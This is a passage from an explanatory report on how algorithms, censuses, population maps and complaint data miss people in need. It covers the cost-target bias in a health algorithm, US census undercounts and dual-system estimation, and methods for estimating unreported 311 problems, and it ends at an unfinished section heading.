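The developer had responded more constructively before publication. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer's team to change the training target to an index that combined health and cost. With the same inputs, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on past data, and the team still hoped to include the improvements in a later version of the product.

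On 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared in print, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth. They told it to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it, according to Government Technology. Two senators then wrote to federal agencies and five large health companies to ask how they were addressing bias in such algorithms (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*). In July 2024, New York issued detailed guidance on insurers' use of AI, but it concerns underwriting and pricing (Gaul and Potesky, 2024, *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance*), which determine who gets insurance and at what price, rather than which patients are chosen for extra care.

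Milliman, which sells a competing set of models called MARA, tested them for racial bias using similar measures (Milliman, 2020). MARA does not use past cost as an input, because high spending can result from poor care rather than illness. Leaving out past cost would not be enough to prevent bias in a model trained to predict cost, since records of diagnoses and medicines also reflect how much care a patient has received.

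Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues report biased algorithms throughout the health system, drawing on their work with dozens of organisations (*Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, 2021). In a passage quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), they say it is "far more common" for an algorithm to aim at the wrong target than to aim at the right one and predict it poorly for underserved groups.

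Later audits suggest that the cost target also causes errors unrelated to race. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) converted the commercial scores into predicted numbers of chronic conditions. The predictions averaged 1.35 conditions, compared with 1.36 observed, but they were wrong in every subgroup that the paper's search method picked out. A new model trained on cost erred in the same subgroups, while one trained on conditions was within a quarter of a condition in all of them. The new cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, an error that a check for racial bias alone would have missed.

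A health system may be able to test a target before it builds a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total cost, avoidable cost and active conditions using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and found this was enough to identify the least biased of the three. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends testing the target before deployment and then reporting who enrols. Enrolment can be unequal even when selection is fair, because patients differ in how easy they are to contact, what language they speak and whether they trust the programme.

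### Incomplete medical histories

Poor records can also distort a model's predictions when its training target is right. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States. The target was whether a participant developed the disease within ten years, which is much closer to need than spending is. The weak input was family history of the disease. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported one, compared with 8.4% of White participants, although Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often. Black participants were also more likely not to know their family history.

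A reported family history was associated with 80% higher odds of cancer for White participants but only 2% higher odds for Black participants. A model that doesn't use race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, and the one Zink and colleagues tested underestimated Black participants' risk. When they added race, the Black share of the half the model rated as higher-risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, in a sample that was 69% Black. The change barely improved how well the model ranked people within either group.

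Missing family histories can explain only a little of this shift. If Black participants had a family history as often as White participants, about 2.7% of those with none on record would have one. If these hidden cases had 80% higher odds, they would raise the odds for all Black participants with no recorded history by about 2%. Even if the true share with a family history were 20%, the increase would be about 12%. The model found that Black participants with no recorded history had 38% higher odds than White participants with none, so most of the difference probably has other causes. Zink and colleagues suggest unequal screening, access to care and environmental factors.

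Incomplete medical histories do more direct harm when software uses them to decide whom to consider. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients and found that the availability and detail of family history differed by sex, race, ethnicity and language. A program that selects patients by their recorded family history of cancer will miss those whose doctors never asked about it.

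The remedy depends on whether the error is in the model's inputs or in the outcome it is trained to predict. Including race can help correct for unreliable inputs when a model predicts illness, but when it predicts spending, including race only makes those spending predictions more accurate. Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race may not help when the training target is biased.

### Are diagnoses a better target than costs?

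There is a reasonable case for keeping cost as the target. Insurers record it for everyone they cover, and Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call it well measured. It is also arguably hard to manipulate because somebody has to pay each bill, although clinics can raise costs by treating people unnecessarily. Diagnosis codes, by contrast, exist mainly for billing and can be wrong, as *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* notes.

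A more serious problem with diagnoses is that people have to see a doctor to get one. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of diabetes. Black patients visit primary care doctors less often than White patients in similar health, so a model trained on doctors' diagnoses will underestimate their risk of having the disease. Diagnoses are still closer to illness than costs are, because cost depends on both diagnosis and treatment:

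expected cost = conditions × share diagnosed × spending per diagnosed condition

Suppose patients in two groups have five conditions each. Doctors have diagnosed 90% of the conditions in the first group and 70% in the second. Each diagnosed condition leads to $5,000 of spending in the first group and $4,000 in the second. Average costs are then $22,500 and $14,000 per patient, so the second group looks 38% less ill. If we count diagnoses instead, the averages are 4.5 and 3.5, and the second group looks 22% less ill. Predicting diagnoses therefore removes the error from unequal spending but not the error from unequal diagnosis. If doctors in the 2019 study had missed more conditions in Black patients than in White ones, the true gap at equal scores would have been wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions to 3.8.

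Testing everyone would avoid this problem. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* describes a dataset in which everyone in the study had a blood test for diabetes, including people who had never been diagnosed. A hospital's test results are less complete because they cover only patients whose doctors ordered a test.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, sets a similar standard for audits. It requires a measure of need that is independent of the training target and comes from outside the model's own data. A count of diagnoses would probably fail this test if it came from the same insurance claims as the model's inputs. If no available measure passes, the framework treats the audit's result as provisional until someone obtains a better one.

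Insurance claims contain no costs or diagnoses for people without insurance. The 2019 study covered only patients with commercial insurance or Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. It therefore left out uninsured people and apparently also those who had only Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. An uninsured person with five untreated conditions has no claims to score and so cannot appear on the candidate list, whichever target the developer chooses.

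## Whom does a census miss, and how is the miss measured?

Unlike insurance claims, a census is meant to count everyone, whether or not they have asked for anything. It still misses some people and counts others twice, and these errors affect many later decisions about who gets help.

In the United States, the census held every ten years decides how the states share the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and guides spending. The Census Bureau's *The Currency of Our Data* (2023) reports that 353 federal programmes used Bureau data to distribute more than $2.8 trillion in the 2021 fiscal year. That is the latest official figure, but it includes over $700 billion of pandemic spending. It also counts every programme that makes any use of Bureau data, including data from yearly surveys, so a corrected census would redirect only a fraction of the money. An unofficial tally, POGO's *Census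 Matters*, found 371 such programmes in 2023.

Other surveys depend on the census. Statisticians use it to choose which areas to sample, then weight the answers to match its totals. Suppose a census counts 10,000 young renters in a city, and 100 of them answer a survey on hunger. Each answer then represents 100 people. If the city really has 11,000 young renters, the survey will understate the number of hungry ones by about 9%, even if everyone answers honestly. A model trained on such a survey, like the one used to choose aid recipients in Togo, can reproduce the error.

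### More men than the census implied

Americans had long suspected that their census missed people, but they had no independent list to check it against until the military draft. In October 1940, six months after the census, the law required men aged 21 to 35 to register. The sociologist Daniel Price later found that about 3% more men had registered than the census implied. For Black men, the gap was about 13%.

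The draft was a good check because men who ignored census takers still had a strong reason to register for it. But Price could compare only totals. The true undercount was larger than the gap he found if some men had avoided both the census and the draft, and smaller if some had registered twice.

### Matching two lists

Matching individual records reveals more than comparing totals. After each recent census, the Bureau has run a *post-enumeration survey*, in which interviewers visit a sample of homes independently of the census and the Bureau checks which of the people they find are in the census records. It then estimates the whole population by *dual-system estimation*, the method biologists use to count fish by tagging some and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch:

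estimated population = (people in census × people in survey) / people in both

Suppose a census counts 900 people in a town, and an independent survey finds 500, of whom 450 are also in the census. The census therefore counted 90% of the people in the survey. If it counted 90% of everyone in the town, the population is 900 × 500 / 450 = 1,000.

| | In survey | Not in survey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
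| In census | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Not in census | 50 | 50 (estimated) | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

If the census and the survey both miss another 100 people, perhaps because those people avoid anyone who looks official, the true population is 1,100. The counts of 900, 500 and 450 stay the same, so the estimate is still 1,000.

The method assumes independence, which means that being in the census makes no difference to a person's chance of being in the survey. That assumption fails in this town, where the survey found half of the people in the census (450 of 900) but only a quarter of those outside it (50 of 200). Statisticians call the resulting error *correlation bias*. The two lists can't reveal it because they give only the number of people in both, in the census only and in the survey only, and the method needs the independence assumption to estimate the number in neither. An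 analyst who somehow knew that the odds of being in the survey were three times as high for people in the census could multiply that estimate by three, from 50 to 150, and get the right total, but that ratio can't be calculated from the lists.

Independence can fail even if nobody is hiding. Suppose the census and the survey each have a 95% chance of finding any one of 800 people in a town, and a 50% chance of finding any one of the other 200. Each list then contains 860 people, with 772 on both, so the formula gives 958 instead of 1,000. If the analyst can tell the two groups apart and estimates each separately, the formula gives the correct totals of 800 and 200. Statisticians therefore allow for characteristics such as age, race and whether people own their homes. They can do this only for characteristics they have recorded, and fear of the authorities usually isn't recorded.

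The Bureau's second method, *demographic analysis*, estimates the population from records kept for other reasons, as the draft registrations were, so it doesn't depend on finding people at home. It starts with birth records, subtracts deaths, adds net immigration and uses Medicare enrolment to help estimate the number of older people. The method is weakest on immigration, which is hard to measure, and it gives only national figures for broad groups.

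### The 2020 results

The 2020 census counted the total American population very accurately. The Census Bureau (2022) estimated from its survey that the count was too low by 782,000 people, or 0.24%, which was not statistically different from zero. Estimates from demographic analysis ranged from a 0.22% overcount to a 1.21% undercount, depending mainly on assumptions about immigration, births and the number of older people.

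That total is the net of large errors in opposite directions. The Bureau estimated 18.8 million omissions, meaning people whom the census did not count correctly. They were nearly offset by about 7 million records that were duplicates or other mistakes and about 11 million imputed records, for which the Bureau filled in some or all of the details statistically. Some of the imputed records stood for real people among the omissions, so the census did not miss all 18.8 million.

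The errors also differed between groups. In the table, a minus sign means an undercount.

| Group | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | −4.88% | −5.64% |
| Hispanic | −1.54% | −4.99% |
| Black | −2.06% | −3.30% |
| Children under 5 | −0.72% | −2.79% |
| Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | +1.02% | +1.28% |
| Non-Hispanic White | +0.83% | +1.64% |
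| Asian | 0.00% | +2.62% |

The figures for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders are not statistically different from zero in either year. The increase in the undercount is statistically significant for Hispanic people, but not for Black people or people on reservations. The 2020 census also undercounted renters by 1.48% and overcounted homeowners by 0.43%. American Indians living in tribal areas outside reservations had no significant undercount, so the undercount isn't the same for everyone in a group.

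Correlation bias shows most clearly in the counts of young children. Demographic analysis put their undercount at 5.4% in 2020, nearly twice the survey's figure, and at 4.6% in 2010, more than six times the survey's figure. Birth records are fairly complete, so the higher figures are probably closer to the truth. A likely reason for the survey's lower figures is that a parent who leaves a baby off the census form also forgets, or declines, to mention the baby to an interviewer. The two methods also disagree about adults aged 18 to 29, but the survey's exclusion of college dormitories may explain some of that difference.

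The survey also found significant errors in 14 states. The Census Bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022) lists undercounts of 5.04% in Arkansas, 4.78% in Tennessee and 4.11% in Mississippi, and overcounts of 6.79% in Hawaii and 5.45% in Delaware. By these estimates, a programme that paid the same amount for each counted resident would give Hawaii 12% more per actual resident than Arkansas. Three of the undercounted states are among the country's poorest, but the survey also found an undercount in Illinois and an overcount in Ohio, so the errors don't simply follow state income. The Bureau says the survey can't explain why a particular state had an error.

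Census errors can be far larger than the margins that decide House seats. New York lost a seat after the 2020 census and would have kept it with 89 more residents, if every other state's count had stayed the same. Minnesota, which narrowly kept one of its seats, had an estimated overcount of 3.84%, or roughly 200,000 people. New York was overcounted by nearly the same percentage, so correcting both states' counts would not necessarily have saved New York's seat.

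### Should the government adjust the count?

If the Bureau can estimate that it missed 5% of Hispanic residents, it could adjust the count to include them. Big cities and civil rights groups argued for this in the 1980s and 1990s. They said that an unadjusted count is also an estimate, with a known bias against places where many poor people and minorities live. Sending more census takers can't fully remove that bias, since many of the people missed don't open the door.

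Opponents of adjusting the census had practical and legal objections. They argued that a survey can measure the average error for a large group much better than the error in a particular town. Suppose the census misses 5% of a group nationally but only 1% in one town, where it counts 990 of 1,000 people. Applying the national correction raises the town's count to 1,042, turning an undercount of 10 into an overcount of 42. Opponents also feared that officials could choose between statistical methods knowing which party each would favour.

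In 1991 the commerce secretary, Robert Mosbacher, overruled the Bureau's recommendation to adjust the 1990 count. The Supreme Court upheld his decision in 1996. For the 2000 census, the Clinton administration planned to use sampling to count some of the households that did not respond, and then to adjust the results with a survey. The Republican-controlled House of Representatives sued. In January 1999 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Census Act forbids using sampling to divide House seats between states.

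The Court based its decision on the statute and did not decide whether the Constitution, which calls for an "actual Enumeration", also forbids sampling. It also did not stop the government from using sampling for other purposes, such as distributing funds, and the law requires the commerce secretary to do so where feasible. Congress could therefore have one set of population figures for apportioning House seats and another for distributing funds.

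Later revisions to the 2000 undercount estimate strengthened the practical case against adjustment. In early 2001 the follow-up survey indicated that the census had missed a net 3.3 million people. The Bureau decided against adjusting because it could not explain why the survey disagreed with demographic analysis. By 2003 it had found many more duplicate records and revised its estimate to a net overcount of about 1.3 million. Duplicates matter because the formula should include only correct census records. If 30 of the 900 records in the earlier example were duplicates, the estimate should be 870 × 500 / 450, or about 967, rather than 1,000. Mistakes in matching also cause errors. If the Bureau failed to recognise 10 of the 450 people on both lists, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to about 1,023.

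The 2000 episode shows the danger of adjusting within a few months, before anyone has checked the survey thoroughly. It is a weaker argument against adjusting funding formulas a few years later, since those formulas operate for the rest of the decade. Correlation bias is also a weaker objection than it may seem. In the town of 1,100, the adjusted figure of 1,000 is still too low, but it has half the error of the original count.

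For now, adjustment has little official support. The Bureau told states that they could not use its 2020 survey to change their counts. In January 2026 it called the leftover rules from the 2000 plan obsolete and deleted them, according to The Census Project's *Rule Change on Releasing Decennial Census Population Information* (2026). In its *Florida petition for rulemaking to Census Bureau*, the Florida Attorney General's Office argues that the Constitution and federal law prohibit all statistical methods in the census. Florida was undercounted by 3.48% in 2020, so the state is opposing a kind of correction that might have raised its official count.

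### Villages under reservoirs

Many countries have no recent post-enumeration survey, and a national one would give little information about a single valley. Aid agencies and researchers often use gridded population maps instead. These divide the world into squares between about 100 metres and 1 kilometre across and estimate how many people live in each. Their makers start with census totals for districts and spread the people over the squares, either evenly or using clues such as buildings and night-time lights in satellite images.

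*Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) tests these maps against counts of people resettled for large dams. Dam builders have to move the people who live where the reservoir will be, and dam authorities usually count them on the ground. For 307 reservoirs in 35 countries, the paper adds up the people each map had placed inside the reservoir's outline before the flooding and compares the totals with the reported number of people resettled.

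All five maps showed too few people, with shortfalls of 53% for WorldPop, 65% for GWP, 67% for GRUMP, 68% for LandScan and 84% for GHS-POP. A planner using a map with a 53% shortfall would expect about 1,900 people in a valley that had 4,000. The errors were no smaller in richer countries. WorldPop's shortfall fell from about 80% in its map for 2000 to 32% in its map for 2010, but the comparison ends there, so it does not test current maps. Two-thirds of the sites (203) were in China, and many countries had only one or two.

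Láng-Ritter and colleagues argue that the main cause is probably incomplete rural censuses, because census data are the main input to all five maps. But a map based on a perfect census could have the same shortfall if it put people in the wrong places. Suppose a hilly district has 10,000 people on 100 square kilometres, and 3,000 of them live on the 10 square kilometres of its valley floor. A map that spreads the population evenly puts 1,000 people in the valley, a shortfall of 67%, although the district total is right. Reservoirs flood valley floors, where people in hilly country often live. The differences between the maps also suggest that placement matters, since differences in census data are unlikely to explain why GHS-POP's estimates were so much lower than WorldPop's.

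Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, who include makers of the maps, published a formal reply disputing the claim of a systematic rural undercount. WorldPop, which produced the most accurate of the five maps, says in *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* that the researchers used a flawed design and misread local anomalies. The critics have an interest in defending their products, but they are right that reservoir sites are not a random sample of the countryside. In a separate commentary, *Billions uncounted?*, Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) call the study a valuable contribution.

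The original team has since narrowed its claim. According to a note added in November 2026 to Aalto University's *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, the study does not estimate the world total, and people may have been counted but mapped in the wrong place. The study is therefore poor evidence that billions of people are missing from censuses, but better evidence that the older maps were unreliable for particular valleys. That is still a serious problem for an agency deciding where to build a clinic or send vaccines, because it may pass over a village if the map shows the residents on the far side of a mountain, even if the national total includes them.

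### A smaller test for 2030

The United States is preparing its next census with less testing than it had planned. The Census Bureau chose six sites for a 2026 trial but kept only two, Huntsville in Alabama and Spartanburg in South Carolina. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Why the 2026 Census Test Puts Fair Representation at Risk* (2026) lists the other four as Colorado Springs, western Texas, western North Carolina and tribal lands in Arizona. According to GAO's *2030 Census* (2026), the Bureau also cut back or dropped 10 of the 19 activities it had meant to test, including an online form for people in group housing such as dormitories.

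The trial offered its questionnaire only in English, while the 2020 census was available in 12 other languages. The cuts removed the tribal site and any Spanish version, although people on reservations and Hispanic people had the largest undercounts in 2020. Officials told GAO that they dropped the four sites because they were not in a pilot using postal workers, and that their new software could not handle the questionnaire until 2027. The Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, agreed that it should test the missing features before settling the 2030 design. The Bureau will have fewer people to do this work, as its staff fell by 16% between January and October 2025.

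The 2026 census test used a questionnaire from a longer survey, which took about 40 minutes to complete online instead of 10 and asked about citizenship. In *Confusion and suspicion over 2026 census test questions in South Carolina city*, Schneider (2026) collected online comments from residents who found the questions about health and mortgages intrusive, and from one who warned neighbours about "scammers". These comments are anecdotes, and the Bureau did not answer Schneider's question about response rates.

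It is sensible to test using postal workers to count people, because they already visit almost every address. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Oversight Issues Observed During the 2026 Census Test* (2026) reports that in the first month, supervisors in Spartanburg could not see the hours or case notes of the 20 carriers who counted people on their delivery rounds. That makes it harder to judge how well the carriers did.

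A proposed rule could change the 2030 count more than any of these methods. In *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), published in September, the Census Bureau says that it wants to be faithful to the Constitution, that residence involves an element of allegiance and that the count should be "colorblind". The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) summarises the main changes. The count used to divide House seats would exclude noncitizens without permanent residence (a green card). A person's usual residence would become the place where they lawfully spent the most days between 3 January and 1 April, backed by records such as tax forms. The census would no longer ask about race or ethnicity.

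Leaving out noncitizens would be a deliberate exclusion rather than an undercount, and better fieldwork could not correct it. Relying on tax records could cause unintended errors, depending on how the Bureau treats people who have none, such as children and many informal workers. Without questions about race, the Bureau also could not directly calculate undercounts like those in the table above, because it needs a census count for each racial group. It could try to use other records instead, but those are also incomplete. The public sent nearly 150,000 comments by the 2 November deadline, most of them opposed, though 45 House Republicans wrote in support. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, when The Census Project described the response.

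### India's digital count

India is holding its first census since 2011, and its first digital one. Between April and September 2026, census workers listed buildings and households and asked 33 questions about housing (The Pioneer (2026), *Census 2027 Phase 1 completed in 23 States and UTs*). The count of people began on 1 December in Goa, Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and most of Uttarakhand. The count will also record caste more widely than earlier censuses since independence, which recorded it only for the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with special legal status (Ranjan (2026), *Census 2027*, in The New Indian Express).

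Residents can first fill in the form online during a 15-day window. Census workers using a phone app then visit every household, whether or not it has responded, according to IANS's *Census 2027* (2026). A family without internet access therefore stays on the list, unlike disaster survivors in the United States who couldn't apply for federal aid without an email address. The visits can still miss people who sleep on the street or in buildings that the first phase failed to list.

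The timetable could also cause errors in counting people who move between states. Fieldwork in the four early states, including a final round of checks, ends on 9 January, while visits in most of the country start on 25 January. A labourer who works in Delhi in December and goes home to Uttar Pradesh in mid-January could be missed by both counts, and one who travels the other way could be counted twice. Census workers can prevent some of these errors by asking where people usually live. Press reports differ on the date to which the early count refers. IANS gives 5 January, and Hindustan Times' *Census 2027* (2026) gives 1 March.

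### The surveys that lost their funding

In many poorer countries, the best data on health between censuses came from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which the United States paid for. According to Abdel Ghany's *Written evidence* to a British parliamentary committee (2026), the programme carried out more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries from 1984, covering topics such as child deaths, vaccination, contraception and water. The US government ended it in January 2025 and cancelled a contract worth about $237 million. This affected about 60 planned surveys, including work already under way in 25 countries.

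The Gates Foundation provided $39 million in July 2025, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The money keeps the existing data online and pays to finish interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 countries. It does not cover new surveys elsewhere or training for local statisticians. Abdel Ghany, who uses the data in her research, accepts that relying on one donor and one contractor was risky, and sees a strong case for cheaper surveys led by the countries themselves.

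Losing a household survey does a different kind of damage from an undercount, because a health ministry can no longer tell how many sick children never reached a clinic. Clinic records continue to arrive, but they cover only the people who did. Similarly, the Center for Global Development's *Impact Data Helped Saved PEPFAR. What About Everything Else?* (2026) says that because of cuts to data collection, aid agencies didn't know where many food-insecure people were in 2025. A United Nations task force reportedly plans to publish long-term replacement options for the health surveys in March 2027, 15 months before the Gates grant runs out.

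## How can need that nobody reported be estimated?

Most agencies have only reports of a problem, not a household survey of it. As in the storm example, a low count can mean few problems or little reporting, and the reports alone don't show which. An analyst has to add either a fact from outside the reports or an assumption about how people come to report problems. Kansas City had an outside fact to add because its staff had already inspected its streets. Most of the methods below are attempts to estimate need with less information than that.

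### Timing the second call

Several people often report the same fallen branch, and many analysts throw the duplicates away. Liu and colleagues realised that the duplicates contain the missing fact. Once somebody has reported a branch, the city knows that it exists and can time how quickly other people report it too. (Dual-system estimation of a census undercount also relies on repeat sightings.) The calculation is short:

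reporting rate = later reports / days of observation after the first report

Suppose residents report 100 fallen branches, and an inspector reaches each one three days after the first report. If 60 duplicate reports arrive during those 300 incident-days, the reporting rate is 60 / 300 = 0.2 per branch per day. If people report at a steady rate, the average wait before the first report is 1 / 0.2, or five days, even though nobody recorded when the branches fell.

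The count has to exclude first reports. Every branch in the log has one by definition, so including them would give 160 / 300, or 0.53 a day, and an average wait of less than two days. The clock may stop when an inspector arrives, even if the agency inspects branches with many reports sooner. But when it stops can't depend on what happens afterward, because an analyst who always stopped it just before the second report would never count a duplicate.

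Liu and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 reports about New York's street trees. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition waited an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens before someone reported it. For a low-risk problem with roots, sewers or sidewalks, the averages were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Residents of denser, richer, better-educated and whiter areas reported faster, although each association was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in the White share of residents was associated with a 6% higher reporting rate.

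In more than 900,000 Chicago reports, residents were again quickest to report urgent problems, above all open fire hydrants. Some of the demographic patterns differed from New York's, however, so a city can't assume another's reporting rates apply to it.

The results also cast doubt on a simpler method, which assumes that problems are equally common everywhere and so treats a high count of reports as a sign of a high reporting rate. In New York, areas with more reported incidents per tree had slightly lower estimated reporting rates, so the simpler method would have had a slight tendency to rank neighbourhoods in reverse order.

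Tropical Storm Isaias made it possible to test the method because the time of the damage was roughly known. When the storm struck on 4 August 2020, the parks department received 15,266 requests in a day, instead of the usual 200 or so. Liu and colleagues sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted reporting delay. The correlation between predicted and actual delays was 0.88 for the group averages but only 0.20 for individual incidents. The method is therefore useful for comparing places and types of problem, but poor at estimating when a particular incident happened.

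That test covered only damage that somebody reported within ten days. Incidents that nobody ever reports are missing from the method's data. An analyst can extrapolate to them from the reporting rate. At 0.2 reports a day, a branch that lies in the street for ten days has a 14% chance of going unreported. But this assumes that unreported branches resemble reported ones, and a branch behind a vacant lot where nobody walks may have a reporting rate close to zero.

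Even for reported incidents, the waits in days are less certain than the comparisons between places. The fitted New York model treats 66% of incidents as unable to attract a second report, perhaps because the request was personal or an official had marked the spot, and the reporting rate comes from the remaining third. Leaving out this adjustment barely changes the comparisons, but it could make the estimated waits about three times as long.

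The method also needs people to report independently. If one resident posts about a branch in a neighbourhood chat and nine others then call the city, the area looks quick to report. The method works best for problems that strangers come across separately, such as potholes and fallen trees, and badly for bed bugs in a block of flats. The city must also record which reports are duplicates. New York's parks department did this only for incidents it had inspected.

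Where the method works, a city can see which part of a delay to reduce. New York City resolved the most dangerous tree problems within 2 days of the estimated time of damage in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens. If inspection and repair each took a day in Queens, the Bronx and Staten Island, delays there would be about as short as Brooklyn's. They would match Manhattan's only if residents also reported problems sooner.

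### Cold flats and silent tenants

Duplicate reports are less useful for heating failures, because neighbours in the same building talk to each other. In *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025) used a *latent-variable model*, which estimates something unobserved along with the model's other unknowns. Here, the unobserved fact is whether a building's heating or hot water failed during a given winter. The data were 1.6 million complaints made between 2010 and 2018 from New York buildings with at least two homes.

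The model predicts faults from a building's physical traits, such as its age, depth and basement. It predicts whether a household would complain about a fault from the make-up of the neighbourhood, including its age, language and rent levels. If each household complains with probability p, the chance that the city hears about a fault in a building with u homes is

1 − (1 − p)^u

With p at 5%, the city hears about 14% of faults in buildings with three homes and 92% in buildings with 50. Suppose a building has a 30% chance of a fault, based on its physical traits. If no complaint arrives, that chance falls to 27% for the small building and 3% for the large one. The fitting procedure makes this calculation for every building without a complaint, uses the results to re-estimate the effects of the traits, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

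The estimate is reliable only if neighbourhood traits affect whether tenants report faults but not whether faults occur, and physical traits do the reverse. If richer tenants have landlords who fix boilers quickly, the model will misclassify their lack of trouble as a failure to report it.

Something like this seems to have happened. The model associated higher rents, more voting and more graduate education with less reporting, and larger Black populations with more reporting. Boxer and colleagues suspect that tenants in expensive buildings have responsive managers or other ways to get repairs. They also say the result for Black residents may reflect large buildings and more frequent or serious faults rather than a greater willingness to call. These coefficients therefore shouldn't be read as reporting rates.

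A second analysis avoids part of the problem by comparing only buildings that had complained at least once. It counts calls per home for each day the fault lasted, among buildings of similar size with faults of similar length. Areas with more elderly people, households with children and people with limited English made fewer calls than expected. The earlier model had linked limited English among Spanish speakers with more reporting, probably because these residents tend to live in large buildings.

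The most useful result of these estimates may be a list of places to visit. One small area of Staten Island stood out from its surroundings because the model predicted many unreported faults there. Its three residential buildings had 265 homes, all reserved for elderly people, and two of the buildings accepted only those on low incomes. Residents had made 12 heating complaints in eight winters. The heating may have worked well, which the model cannot determine but an inspector could check in a day.

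### Evidence from next door

Floods cross district boundaries, so a district with no reports has probably flooded if residents of all the neighbouring districts report flooding. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, applied this idea to New York after Hurricane Ida in 2021. Their model estimates how strongly flooding in one census tract is correlated with flooding in adjacent tracts, and lets the reporting rate vary with residents' income, race, education, age and housing. It assumes that nobody reports a flood that didn't happen.

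The team estimated that each neighbouring tract that is flooded instead of dry multiplies a tract's odds of flooding by about 1.8. For a tract with six neighbours, the odds are about 37 times as high if all of them flooded as if none did. Pooling data from three storms, the team also estimated that the average reporting rate was 24% higher for White residents than for Black residents, and 18% higher than for Hispanic residents.

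The model is weakest where there are no reports from a whole cluster of tracts. Suppose ten adjoining tracts flood and nobody reports it, because the residents share a language barrier or a power cut. The tracts in the middle are surrounded by others without reports, so the model underestimates the chance that they flooded. Demographic data can reduce this error if the same groups also under-report elsewhere. The assumption that neighbouring tracts flood together can also fail when a flood is caused by one blocked drain or a low underpass, since the water may never reach the next tract.

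Agostini and colleagues had no record of where it had flooded, so they tested the model on later reports. They fitted it to reports from roughly the first four hours, when 177 of 2,221 tracts had reported, and predicted which tracts would report over the following days. Given a tract that later reported and one that didn't, the model ranked the first higher 68% of the time. Ranking tracts by how many of their neighbours had reported was right 65% of the time.

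A version that assumed the same reporting rate everywhere also scored 68%, but its rankings would lead to inspections in different places. Among tracts with no reports, the 100 it ranked most likely to have flooded had too few non-White and less-educated residents relative to their share of the population. The version with varying rates came closer to that share. This spreads inspections more fairly but doesn't prove greater accuracy, because floods don't necessarily affect groups in proportion to their numbers. In simulations, where the true floods were known, the version with varying rates was better at finding unreported ones (64% against 52%). But the simulated data came from the same model, so this shows only that the method works if its assumptions hold.

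### Looking at the street instead

Dashboard cameras record floods that nobody reported. *Bayesian Modeling of Zero-Shot Classifications for Urban Flood Detection* (Franchi, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses 926,212 dashcam images from vehicles, mostly ride-hailing cars, in New York during a storm on 29 September 2023. The researchers used an AI model to judge whether each image showed more than a foot of standing water, then combined its answers with data on drainage, elevation and neighbouring tracts.

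About a million people lived in the tracts that this method rated as high-risk. Of these, 433,079 lived in tracts with no flood-related 311 reports, including 113,738 in tracts that also had no flood sensor and no flooding predicted by the city's stormwater maps. At the same estimated risk, tracts with higher incomes and more White or Asian residents were more likely to have sent a report, and tracts with more Hispanic residents were less likely. The threshold for "high-risk" was generous, so these figures count people living near probable floods rather than people whose homes flooded.

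Cameras, too, cover some areas poorly. The typical tract had 220 images, but about one in twenty tracts had fewer than 50. If 1% of the views in a tract showed deep water, there would be a 61% chance that none of 50 images showed it. Drivers also turn back from flooded streets, so the worst-flooded ones may appear in few images.

The other outside fact comes from inspections that follow a schedule instead of complaints. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* combines 9.6 million New York complaints of 139 types with about a million such inspections of five types. The team had to remove rat inspections that complaints had triggered, since these would have carried the complaints' bias into the ground truth. They kept the block-by-block sweeps, which they recognised because inspectors had visited many buildings in one tract in the same week.

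Predictions from complaints alone had a correlation of 0.10 with later inspection ratings, compared with 0.53 for the combined model. The complaints-only model was much better at predicting future complaints (0.54 against 0.24), so it would have seemed successful to anyone without inspection ratings to check it against.

Most of the improvement came from the inspections. Complaints helped predict the ratings for rats, but added little for streets, parks, food premises or consumer complaints. The model assumes that, on average, people report the 134 types without inspections much as they report the other five. Nobody has tested that assumption on real ratings, and the large difference between a dangerous branch and a damaged sidewalk in the tree data is a reason to doubt it.

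### When a busy place goes quiet

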